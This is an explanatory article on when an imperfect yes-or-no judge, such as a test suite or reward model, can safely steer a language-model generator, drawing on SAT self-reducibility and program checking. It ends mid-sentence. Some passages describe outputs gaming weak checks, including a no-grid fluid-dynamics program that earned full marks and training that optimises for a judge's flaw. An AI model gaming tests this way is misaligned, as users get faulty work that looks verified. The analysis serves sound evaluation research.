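# When a reliable yes-or-no judge can safely drive a generator

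## Generators, judges and where accuracy is measured

Many problems have a decision version, which has a yes-or-no answer, and a search version, which requires finding a solution. For example, the decision version of a timetable puzzle is whether any timetable avoids every clash, and the search version is to produce one. In computational complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take, an oracle is an imagined device that always answers some question correctly. A large class of problems is self-reducible, which means that a full solution can be built using only a yes-or-no oracle, one question at a time.

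Many AI systems now combine a generator, which produces candidate answers, with a judge, which accepts, rejects or scores each one. The generator is usually a language model sampled many times. The judge can be a classifier, a proof checker, a test suite, a critic (a second language model instructed to look for faults) or a reward model (a neural network trained to predict how good an answer is). Its verdicts determine which candidates reach the user, or which kinds of answer training makes more common. Unlike an oracle, which never errs, most of these judges make mistakes. Whether a judge with a good record can safely replace an oracle depends on what happens to its few mistakes once it starts selecting candidates.

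### A program and its tests

One example of a generator and a judge is a model that writes programs and a test suite that accepts or rejects them. A task in HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, is to write a function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The tests run a candidate function on a few pairs of lists and accept it if every result matches the expected one.

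*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) shows a program that ChatGPT wrote to return the sorted elements two lists share. The program passes all of HumanEval's own tests for the task even though it is wrong. It collects the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line turns the sorted list into a set, and Python sets don't keep order. The results the tests call for, such as 2, 3 and 4, happen to come out sorted anyway, whereas the result for two lists that both hold 6, 8 and 1 does not. A judge makes a false accept when it passes a wrong candidate like this one.

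The opposite mistake is a false reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a clear example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real issue in open-source software without seeing the tests. In one task, which concerns the Python code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. A correct repair that gives the function a different name fails with an import error.

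Neither mistake is unusual. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for that benchmark and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. Of the 500 tasks selected, 26 still had tests that accepted wrong patches (changes to existing code). Such flaws are also hard to count. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the later benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, experienced engineers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 4.1%.

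After a false reject, the generator can produce more samples until the judge accepts a correct one, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. This fails only if the judge rejects every correct answer, which the pylint tests come close to doing. A false accept, however, ends the search, and the user receives the faulty program.

Two rates describe how often a judge errs in each direction, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, builds a theory of selection on them. The true-accept rate is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Suppose that the model writes 100 programs for the list task and the suite sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

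| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 correct programs | 27 | 3 |
| 70 wrong programs | 7 | 63 |

The suite has a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 10%, and it gives the right verdict on 90 programs out of 100. But only 27 of the 34 programs it accepts are correct. That share, 79%, is the precision, and it depends on how often the generator is right as well as on the judge.

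All of this requires a way to decide which programs are correct. Somebody has to choose this true standard, which is what the judge ought to be measuring. Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests about eightyfold, and Stroebl and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes the larger suite. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the true standard can be human preference, a proof checker or a test suite. The same suite can therefore be the judge in one study and the true standard in another. If a study uses it as both, the results will show no false accepts, even if the suite passes incorrect programs.

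A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether tests or human reviewers define a correct answer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to a failure to fix the issue. A patch that fixes the bug in ugly code can therefore count as correct by the tests but as a false accept by the maintainers' standard. The maintainers' decisions are also noisy. They approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and METR's estimate of roughly half accounts for this.

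### Before and after selection

If you ask a language model for the same program a hundred times, with some randomness in its choice of words, it will return many different programs, some often and some very rarely. The base distribution gives the probability that the generator produces each possible output, before any judge is used to select outputs or train the generator. The 100 programs in the table are a small sample from such a distribution.

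Coverage is the chance that at least one of n samples is correct. If each sample independently has a probability p of being correct, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that gets a task right one time in twenty reaches 64% with 20 samples. The formula applies to one task at a time. If a model always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other, its average success rate is 50%, and its average coverage is still 50% after a thousand samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) treats coverage and the ability to identify correct samples as separate requirements, since a correct program is of no use if nobody can identify it.

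"Coverage" has other meanings in related work. Programmers use it for how much of a program its tests run, and Huang and colleagues use it for an average density ratio.

The density ratio of an output is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the base distribution. In the table, the suite keeps 34 of 100 programs, so each program it keeps has a ratio of 100/34, or about 2.9, and each rejected program has a ratio of zero. The seven wrong programs it keeps have the same ratio as the 27 correct ones.

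KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, condenses all the ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs after selection:

KL = Σ Q(y) · log( Q(y) / B(y) )

Here y runs over all outputs, B(y) is the probability of y under the base distribution, and Q(y) is its probability after selection. For the table, the result is the logarithm of 2.9, which is about 1.08 with natural logarithms. Because the measure is logarithmic, the shifts from successive selections add. A filter that keeps half of all outputs shifts the distribution by 0.69, and a second that keeps half of the remainder shifts it by another 0.69.

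KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one program becomes much more likely. If a program's probability rises from a base of one in 10,000 to one in 100, and all other probabilities shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is under 0.04, although that program is now a hundred times likelier. This is a reason to look also at the largest ratio of new to base probability. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to work out how long selection among finished answers takes.

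### Finished and unfinished answers

An outcome judge checks whether a finished answer is right. A test suite is an outcome judge because it needs a whole program. A process judge assesses whether an unfinished answer can still end up right, or how likely that is. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise divides reward models into those for complete sequences and those for partial ones, and adds that the latter are typically harder to learn. As a rule of thumb, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

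Researchers mean different things by judging a process. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral. They trained a model to predict the labels and scored a solution by the probability that every step in it is correct. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish this backward-looking judgment of the steps already taken from a forward-looking one, the chance that the path will reach a correct answer. The two judgments can differ. Suppose the model's first line for the list task collects the shared numbers but doesn't drop the repeats. The step is faulty, but a later line can still remove the repeats, and the program may well end up correct. In a proof, every step so far may be valid without bringing the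 proof any closer to its conclusion.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) takes the forward view and defines the quality of an answer after t steps as

q_t = Pr( final answer is correct | the problem and the first t steps ).

The value of a partial answer depends on which model finishes it. A strong model might correctly finish a half-written program nine times in ten, while a weak one almost never would. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore define this value as an average over the base model's own completions, as distinct from the value of the best possible completion.

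An oracle of the kind that complexity theorists use determines whether any correct completion exists. For programs, this is nearly useless because a programmer can follow almost any bad beginning with code that overrides it, so the oracle would nearly always say yes. The probability that a particular generator will finish correctly is more informative. However, it applies only to that generator, so a process judge that learned it from a weak model may be wrong about a strong one.

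### The change of distribution

To measure a judge's accuracy, developers need outputs to test it on, and the obvious choice is what the generator already produces. Huang and colleagues define a judge's error this way, as the squared difference between the judge's score and the true score, averaged over answers from the base distribution. A judge with a small error in this sense is right about typical outputs.

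Selected outputs contain more of whatever the judge scores highly than typical outputs do, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. In the table, wrong programs that pass the suite make up 7% of all the programs the model writes and 21% of those that pass. The central problem with letting a judge drive a generator is that the user receives a different set of outputs from the one the accuracy figure describes.

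*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) defines a test suite's detection rate for a given wrong program as the probability that at least one test exposes it. The suite's false-accept rate is one minus the average detection rate, so it depends on which wrong programs are included in the average. If most of them crash or return nonsense, nearly any suite will look strict. The wrong programs that remain after selection are the ones the suite failed to catch, so running it on them again will not help. The paper also has a stricter measure, which is whether the suite catches every wrong program for the problem. The proportions of different wrong programs do not affect this measure. A judge is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, however that answer was found.

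A judge's rare mistakes matter more as a user searches through more samples. Suppose a judge correctly scores 999 in 1,000 of a generator's programs but gives the top score to the remaining one, which is worthless. A trial on 100 samples has a 90% chance of including no such program. But a user who draws 5,000 programs and takes the highest-scoring one will get a worthless program more than 99% of the time, even though the judge is as accurate as it was in the trial. This effect is called overoptimization. As the user draws more samples, the judge's score for the chosen program keeps rising while its quality by the true standard falls.

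*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a real test suite with a flaw of this sort. The suite tested a computational fluid dynamics task for which a solver normally divides space into a grid and calculates the flow from cell to cell. It gave full marks to a 134-line program that had no grid. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task's specification and reported a fixed zero for one of the tested quantities. The three strongest models all wrote genuine solvers, so their submissions alone would not have revealed the flaw, but a generator under enough pressure to pass might find it.

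### Four ways to use a judge

How far the outputs move from the base distribution depends on how one uses the judge's verdicts. Filtering, or rejection sampling, moves them least. It draws outputs and keeps only those the judge accepts. Drawing more outputs yields more accepted programs, but their expected mix for a given task stays the same.

Best-of-n draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The number of samples matters here because a larger n is more likely to include outputs that the generator seldom produces, which the judge can then select.

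In stepwise guidance, a process judge repeatedly chooses among possible continuations of an unfinished answer until the answer is complete. The selection pressure multiplies across steps. If each choice doubles the selected continuation's probability, then after 20 steps the whole answer is about a million times more likely than under the base distribution.

Training changes the generator itself. A common recipe gives a program a reward of one if it passes the tests and zero if it fails, then adjusts the model so that rewarded programs become more frequent. The judge's earlier verdicts therefore affect which outputs the model produces in the next round. Developers often limit how far the model changes by maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Zhang and colleagues describe a longer loop,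 in which an AI system rewrites its own code or tools and a judge decides which version survives. They warn that if the judge has a flaw, the loop optimises for the flaw rather than the task.

The order from filtering to training is only a rough guide to how much pressure each method applies. For example, picking the better of two programs changes the outputs far less than using a filter that passes one program in a million.

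## How a yes-or-no oracle finds a solution, and what one wrong answer does

An oracle that answers questions about unfinished solutions is an ideal process judge, and computer scientists have studied its uses since the 1970s. Their standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The decision problem is to determine whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes it true. The search problem is to find such an assignment.

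Checking a proposed assignment is easy, since it only takes substituting the values and seeing whether the formula comes out true. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. SAT is in NP, and it is also NP-complete, which means a computer can efficiently translate every other NP problem into it.

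### Fixing one variable at a time

Suppose an oracle correctly answers whether any given formula is satisfiable, and you want an assignment for

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3).

Four questions are enough:

1. Is the formula satisfiable at all? Yes.
2. Is it satisfiable with x1 true? That would take care of the first bracket, but the second would then require x3 to be true and the third would require it to be false. The answer is no, so x1 has to be false.
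3. With x1 false, the last two brackets hold whatever x3 is, and the first needs x2. Is the formula satisfiable with x2 true? Yes.
4. Is it satisfiable with x3 true as well? Yes, since nothing remains to go wrong.

The result is x1 false, x2 true and x3 true. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, one for the formula as a whole and one for each variable. With 100 variables, that is 101 questions, compared with about 10^30 possible assignments.

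The method works because fixing a variable leaves a smaller SAT formula, which the same oracle can handle. This property is called self-reducibility. Timetabling has it too. You put the first class on Monday at nine, ask whether the remaining classes still fit, and continue from there. *Efficiently Listing Projected Trees, and Equivalence of Listing and Enumeration* (2026) gives the general rule for any problem that splits into two smaller ones according to the next bit of the solution. If deciding takes time f, splitting takes time s, and the solution has d bits, finding a solution takes time proportional to (f + s) · d.

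The questions have to come one after another because each depends on the answer before it. In *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) answer "yes" for ordinary sequential computation in polynomial time but find the answer much less clear for fast parallel computation. Asking about each of n variables in a formula of length n means processing roughly n² symbols. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar give a reason to doubt that anyone can do much better. If SAT search reduced to SAT decision in quasi-linear time, barely more than the time it takes to read the formula, then every NP problem would have an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial.

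### Why the question matters

If we replace the formula with a hidden n-bit password, and the oracle can only confirm or reject complete guesses, each "no" rules out just one string, even though the oracle never errs. Finding the password takes up to about 2^n guesses, and half that on average. For 40 bits, the maximum is about a trillion. An oracle that could answer whether the password begins with a given string of bits would reveal it in 40 questions, because each answer would halve the remaining possibilities.

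A SAT oracle is useful for the same reason. Nobody needs an oracle to check a finished assignment, so everything it contributes lies in its answers about unfinished ones. (An estimate of how many solutions each choice leaves open would contribute more still, since it would also allow fair sampling among the solutions.)

A test suite that only passes or fails whole programs is like the password oracle. It works in practice because a language model does better than random guessing. If each sample is correct with probability p, finding a correct one takes 1/p samples on average, which is manageable for many programming tasks. All of the guidance comes from the generator, so even a flawless test suite can't raise p where it is tiny.

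A yes-or-no oracle can help find a factor of a number by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Suppose the number is 91, and the oracle answers whether it has a factor greater than 1 but less than k. Since 91 isn't prime, its smallest such factor is at most its square root, so it lies between 2 and 9. The oracle answers no for k = 6, yes for k = 8 and no for k = 7, so the factor is 7, and 91 = 7 × 13. The same method would find a factor of a 2,048-bit number, the size that many encryption keys use, in about a thousand questions.

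Asking "is N composite?" doesn't help find the factors of N. The answer is "yes" for both 91 and the encryption key, and it leaves no follow-up question to ask. Ordinary computers can already answer this question quickly for very large numbers, but nobody has published a fast way to turn the answers into factors.

Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) describe a less obvious case in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*. A number x is a square modulo N if some y² leaves the remainder x when divided by N. For example, 11 is a square modulo 35 because 9² = 81 leaves the remainder 11. An oracle that recognises such squares is not known to help anyone find y, because the known ways to find y for a general N require the factors of N, and nobody knows how to get those factors from the oracle's answers.

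### Problems that resist the method

In these examples a better question might still exist. Bellare and Goldwasser asked whether some NP problems have no good question, meaning that even a perfect oracle for the decision problem would not make the search easy.

Leslie Valiant had found a weaker result of this kind in the 1970s. Under a standard assumption, he described a search problem in which every input has a solution, so the oracle always answers yes to "is there a solution?" and its answer carries no information. This result depends on the kind of solution required, and the same decision problem might have another kind that is easier to find. In this case, no evidence is needed because the answer is always yes. Bellare and Goldwasser remove this dependence by constructing a decision problem in NP for which search is harder than decision, whichever kind of quickly checkable solution one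 asks for.

Their proof also assumes that EE ≠ NEE, meaning that finding solutions is harder than checking them even for algorithms with doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2^n. Most researchers expect this to be true, but *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) still states the theorem with this condition.

NP-complete problems can't behave this way. The question "Does a solution exist that begins with these bits?" is itself an NP question, so one can translate it into an instance of the complete problem and put it to the same oracle.

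Fixing variables one by one can also fail when the decision algorithm is right only on typical inputs, because it can turn a typical formula into a very untypical one, on which the algorithm may be unreliable. Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1989) studied this average-case setting, in which inputs come from some distribution and an algorithm has to do well on most of them. They found that search and decision are still equivalent for NP as a whole, but with a different reduction. It adds random constraints to the problem until, with luck, exactly one solution remains, and then asks for each bit of that solution separately. None of the questions depends on an earlier answer, so their distribution is fixed in advance. The decision algorithm has to be reliable on that distribution, not just on the original inputs.

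### One wrong answer

Suppose each of the oracle's answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that 100 answers are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So an oracle that is 99% accurate on a single question will probably make at least one mistake over 100 questions.

The search can sometimes succeed despite a wrong answer. In the formula above, if the oracle wrongly answered "no" to x3 being true, the search would set x3 to false, which also satisfies the formula. So 37% is a lower bound on the chance of success, though it is close to the actual chance for a formula with a single satisfying assignment.

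If the errors are independent, a few repetitions remove most of them. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate per question from 1% to about 0.03%, which gives a 97% chance that all 100 majority answers are right. Asking five times raises that chance to 99.9%.

Voting does not correct systematic errors. A deterministic program that misjudges a formula will misjudge it the same way every time. A language model's verdicts vary from run to run, but if it gets a particular question wrong in 80% of its runs, voting only makes the wrong answer more certain. A randomised solver may also accept some inputs about half the time, and voting cannot produce a stable answer for them. The proofs in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) have to treat this case separately.

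If the oracle in the worked example wrongly answers "yes" to x1 being true, and is right from then on, the search fixes x1 as true. It then asks about x2 being true and gets a "no", because the two brackets with x3 still contradict each other, so it makes x2 false. It asks about x3 being true, gets another "no" and makes x3 false. Substituting the finished assignment (x1 true, x2 false, x3 false) into the formula reveals the mistake, because the second bracket, (not x1 or x3), is false.

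This final substitution can't make a false accept, because it doesn't depend on the oracle and it evaluates the formula that defines a correct answer. Formal proof checkers do the same job for mathematics. HumanEval's tests for the list task accepted a wrong program because they tried it on only a few lists.

Gutfreund and colleagues build a search algorithm that also narrows down where the mistake happened. At each variable, it queries the solver on both values. After the false "yes" in the example, it would query x2 true and x2 false and get "no" both times. These answers contradict the earlier "yes", because if the formula with x1 true is satisfiable, it must be satisfiable with at least one value of x2. The algorithm then stops, reports an error and returns three formulas: the one with x1 true, and the two that also fix x2. The solver must be wrong on at least one of them. If the search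 instead reaches a full assignment that doesn't satisfy the original formula when substituted into it, a single formula is enough to show that the solver is wrong, because it has accepted a formula with no variables left that is plainly false.

So the search ends in one of three ways:

| Result | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| "Yes", with an assignment | The formula is satisfiable, however bad the solver is |
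| "Error", with one or three formulas | The solver is wrong on at least one of them |
| "No" | Only that the solver answered "no" to the first question |

The search is weakest in the case in the last row, where the solver wrongly rejects the whole formula at the start. The search then has nothing to substitute and no contradiction to find. A satisfying assignment proves a "yes", but no one knows of a kind of short proof that works for every "no". An unreliable solver can therefore make this search miss solutions but not return a false one.

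### Checking a program and correcting it

For some problems, a program checker can detect a wrong "no". Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan founded the field of program checking by asking how a user could verify a program's answer on one particular input without trusting the program or reading its code. The checker may run the program on other inputs it chooses. It should almost always approve if the program is correct everywhere, and almost always report a bug if the program is wrong on the input in question.

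Their best-known example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same network with different labels on the points. Suppose a program has to decide whether graphs A and B are isomorphic.

If the program answers "yes", the checker asks further questions to build the matching between the points, one point at a time, and then compares the lines. This follows the SAT method, with the comparison taking the place of the final substitution.

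If the answer is "no", the checker flips a coin in secret. It shuffles the labels of A on heads and those of B on tails, then runs the program to test whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to A. If A and B are not isomorphic, a correct program will answer "yes" after every head and "no" after every tail. But if they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so the program's answer can't depend on the coin and is the expected one only half the time. After 20 rounds, a program that was wrong about A and B has less than one chance in a million of passing every round.

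The trick depends on a special feature of graphs, which is that shuffling hides where a copy came from. Bellare and Goldwasser show, under an assumption similar to their earlier one, that some NP problems have no checker at all. When Gutfreund and colleagues wrote, the question of whether SAT and the other NP-complete problems have a checker had long been open.

For some problems, you can correct a program's wrong answers as well as check them. A self-corrector uses a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on any input. Suppose a program should multiply by 37 and give the remainder after division by 101, but it is wrong on the input 5 and nowhere else. Since 37 × 5 is the difference between 37 × 25 and 37 × 20, you can run the program on 25 and 20. It returns 16 and 33, and their difference is −17, which is 84 modulo 101. This is the correct answer, because 37 × 5 is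 185, which leaves a remainder of 84. In general, you pick a random number r, run the program on 5 + r and r, and subtract the second result from the first. Only 2 of the 101 possible choices of r involve running the program on the faulty input.

Computer scientists call this random self-reducibility. The corrector rewrites one fixed question as several related questions, each uniformly random on its own. The program may be consistently wrong on particular inputs, but the corrector queries different inputs each time, so the errors become random and a majority vote works again.

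The same idea works for much harder functions. The permanent of a matrix is a sum like the determinant, except that every term has a plus sign, and computing it is at least as hard as any NP problem. Suppose a program gets the permanent right for all but a fraction 1/(3n) of n-by-n matrices over a large enough finite field. To find the permanent of a particular matrix M, the corrector picks a random matrix X and runs the program on M + X, M + 2X and so on up to M + (n + 1)X. Each of these matrices is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that any of the n + 1 answers is wrong is at most about a third. The permanent of M + kX is a polynomial in k of degree n, so n + 1 correct values determine it, and its value at k = 0 is the permanent of M. Repeating this with new choices of X and taking the most common result makes the chance of error as small as one likes.

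If a problem has enough structure, even a very poor decision algorithm is useful for search. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) deals with functions that compute each output bit from a handful of the bits of a secret n-bit input. The decision problem is to tell such outputs from random bits, and the search problem is to recover the secret. The paper starts with an algorithm that beats chance at the decision problem by only a small margin ε. It constructs a series of distributions that runs from genuine outputs to almost random ones. Because the algorithm behaves differently at the two ends, it must on average behave slightly differently on neighbouring distributions, which gives weak evidence about whether two bits of the secret are equal. Repeating the test on fresh outputs makes this evidence reliable. The resulting search algorithm succeeds with probability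 at least a constant times ε and needs roughly (n/ε)² times as many output bits as the decision algorithm, ignoring logarithmic factors.

There is evidence against a corrector of this type for SAT. Earlier work that Gutfreund and colleagues cite considers methods that would solve every instance of an NP-complete problem by using a solver that is right on most instances of that problem. These methods use questions fixed in advance and have no access to the solver's code. If such a method existed, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever harder problem classes built on NP, would collapse to a low level, which few theorists expect.

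Judges of language models' answers lack this structure too. One can reword an essay and have a reward model score it again, but no equation relates the two scores, and the new version may well share the feature that made the first score wrong.

### Using a solver to find its own mistakes

Gutfreund and colleagues prove that if no efficient algorithm solves SAT on every input, then for any particular efficient algorithm there is an efficient way to produce formulas on which it errs. We therefore can't assume that an imperfect solver's failures are too rare for anyone to encounter. The method uses the solver itself to find these formulas.

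1. Take the solver, which only answers yes or no, and build the three-outcome search from the table on top of it. The search is efficient because the solver is.

2. For a given length n, write down the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which the search does not return an assignment". By assumption, no efficient algorithm solves SAT, so the search must fail somewhere. It never returns a false assignment, so its failures are all missed solutions, and the statement is true for infinitely many values of n.

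3. Turn the statement into a SAT formula, F. This is possible because the statement is itself an NP question. If somebody hands you the missed formula with a satisfying assignment, you can confirm both claims quickly, by substituting the assignment and by running the search.

4. Run the search on F, which is satisfiable whenever the statement is true. If the search reports an error, one of the formulas it names is a mistake by the solver. If it returns "no", the solver has rejected F, and F is the mistake.

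5. The remaining possibility is that the search finds an assignment for F. This assignment spells out a satisfiable formula x that the search is bound to miss. Run the search on x. It can't succeed, so it either reports an error, which again names formulas on which the solver slips up, or returns "no", in which case the solver has wrongly rejected x.

In each case the procedure ends with at most three formulas, and the solver errs on at least one of them. Step 3 shows why the paper builds the search, which never gives a false "yes" on an unsatisfiable formula. If the statement were only that the solver errs on some formula of length n, the error might be a false "yes", which nobody could quickly confirm.

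Picking one of the candidate formulas at random turns this into a distribution of hard inputs. There can be six candidates at a given length, since the procedure produces formulas of two lengths. The solver therefore errs with probability at least 1/6 for infinitely many lengths. So no efficient deterministic algorithm can be right at least 5/6 of the time on every distribution that an efficient program can generate. For randomised solvers, the paper proves the same with 97% in place of 5/6, under a slightly different assumption.

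The procedure needs the solver's code because F has to describe the solver's computation. It also takes more time than the solver because it runs the solver many times, so the theorem doesn't help an attacker with fewer resources than the solver. Gutfreund and colleagues report a later result by Albert Atserias that removes the need for the code in a related setting, where the solver is a small circuit and the attacker can only query it.

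The procedure cannot always prove that the solver failed. A reported error proves that the solver is wrong somewhere, and a rejected x comes with an assignment that satisfies it. But if the solver rejects F, the procedure has no satisfying assignment to show that the answer is wrong. The "no" could be correct, because F is unsatisfiable whenever the search misses no formula of length n. A stronger tool, called a dream-breaker, would output a satisfiable formula together with an assignment that satisfies it, so that anyone could check the failure. Dream-breakers exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. You choose a secret input, compute the output and challenge the algorithm to find an input that produces it. If it fails, you can reveal yours. Whether the hardness of NP alone is enough to build a dream-breaker was an open question when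 the paper was written.

### How hard SAT is now

The theorem depends on SAT being hard in the worst case. Its deterministic version assumes P ≠ NP, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves SAT on every input. Whether this is true is still an open question, although a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. That hypothesis was about 3-SAT, in which every bracket has three variables. It stated that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables.

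OpenAI's refutation is an algorithm whose running time has an exponent proportional to n · log log n / √(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the consequences for the rest of NP are limited. The algorithm gives no new result for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require an exponent smaller than every fixed power of n, and the new algorithm's exponent is far larger than that.

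In practice nothing has changed. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the settings in OpenAI's paper, the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already in use.

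William Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, proposes a more cautious replacement in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). His main reason for believing P ≠ NP also still holds. An efficient SAT algorithm would make every problem in NP easy, and he finds that more convincing than the long record of failed attempts. The weaker conjectures that failed in the same month, about the exact running times of some easier problems, had no such support. Still, three widely believed hardness conjectures failed in that month, which is a reason to treat the remaining ones as unproven.

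### Good on one distribution, bad on another

Gutfreund and colleagues use the name Super-Heuristica for an imaginary world in which SAT is hard in the worst case but one efficient algorithm does well on every distribution that an efficient program can generate. Engineers there could develop one good solver and never worry about where its inputs came from. The theorem shows that this world doesn't exist. If P ≠ NP, a SAT solver can do well only on particular distributions, and somebody who knows the solver can generate another on which it does worse.

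The theorem takes a particular solver and constructs a distribution of formulas that is bad for it, so it doesn't provide one distribution that defeats all efficient solvers. A single distribution that works against every solver does exist, but sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time. The sampler picks a program at random from a slowly growing list of all programs, runs it and uses its output as the formula. Every program that produces bad inputs for some solver eventually appears on the list, but because each is only one of many, the guaranteed error is small.

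These results apply to algorithms that try to decide an NP-complete question, not to reward models or test suites in general. Many useful judges have an easier job. For example, a simple program can check whether an assignment satisfies a formula and be right on every input. A judge that decides whether a half-finished proof can still be completed has a task closer to solving SAT, because for proofs of limited length that question is NP-complete in general. We can't expect such a judge to be right on every input an adversary might construct, so any report of its accuracy has to describe the inputs it was measured on.

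An adversary could also choose its formulas before seeing the solver. *Efficient adversaries* (2026) uses a theorem by Richard Lipton and Neal Young about "anti-checkers". If SAT is hard for circuits somewhat larger than a given size, then every circuit of the given size errs on at least one formula in some fixed, fairly small set. A test suite made of these formulas would never accept a faulty solver of that size. The theorem guarantees that the set exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it.

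## Keeping only the outputs a judge accepts

The satisfiability search never returned a wrong assignment, because it could check the final one by substituting it into the formula. Filtering with a test suite or a language model has no such final check, so any wrong output the judge accepts reaches the user.

### From error rates to precision

Let p be the generator's success rate on a task, t the judge's true-accept rate and f its false-accept rate. On each draw, the judge accepts a correct output with probability tp and a wrong one with probability f(1 − p). The precision is therefore

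precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

A judge with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05 gives the right verdict on 95% of outputs, however often the generator succeeds. If the generator succeeds half the time, 1,000 draws contain on average 500 correct outputs, of which the judge accepts 475, and 500 wrong ones, of which it accepts 25, so the precision is 95%. If the generator succeeds 1% of the time, 1,000 draws contain on average 10 correct outputs, of which the judge accepts 9.5, and 990 wrong ones, of which it accepts 49.5, so the precision is 16%.

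Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct output by t/f, which is 19 for this judge. Even odds become 19 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 19 to 99. To reach 95% precision on the hard task, the judge would need a ratio of about 1,900, which means accepting only one in every 2,000 wrong outputs.

A user won't notice the problem from how long the search takes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for this kind of sampling, the average number of draws until the judge accepts something is one divided by its acceptance rate. On the hard task, the flawed judge needs an average of 17 draws, while a judge with the same true-accept rate and no false accepts would need 105. The flawed judge finishes sooner because most of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

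### What more samples add

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct output after N samples. The user picks at random among the accepted samples, and if there are none, the attempt counts as a failure. With s = tp + f(1 − p) for the acceptance rate, the chance of success is

S_N = (tp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the precision and the second is the chance that the judge accepts anything at all. Only the second depends on N, so success rises towards the precision and stops there. On the hard task, with p = 0.01, the formula gives:

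| Samples | Success with t = 0.95, f = 0.05 | Success with t = 0.95, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 16.1% | 61.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.1% | 99.99% |

Once the judge accepts one output, more samples for the same task add nothing. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success as a fixed plan and cost 5 to 25% less.

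The two judges in the table perform almost equally well with few samples. The gap between them is at most N · f(1 − p), and so at most N · f. When both judges check the same samples, they accept the same correct outputs, so their results can differ only if the flawed judge accepts a wrong one. The chance of that is f(1 − p) on a single draw, and at most N times as high over N draws. A judge that accepts one wrong output in 10,000 therefore loses at most one percentage point over 100 samples.

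The actual loss can be much smaller than this limit. For the judge in the table, the limit at ten samples is about 50 percentage points, but the actual loss is 1.8 points. Most batches in which this judge accepts a wrong output had no correct one anyway.

### A bound for any way of selecting

A similar argument covers every method that returns one of N samples, including choosing the highest score. Suppose the judge errs on a share e of the base distribution for a task. The selected output can only be one of those errors if at least one of the N samples is. Each sample is an error with probability e, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So

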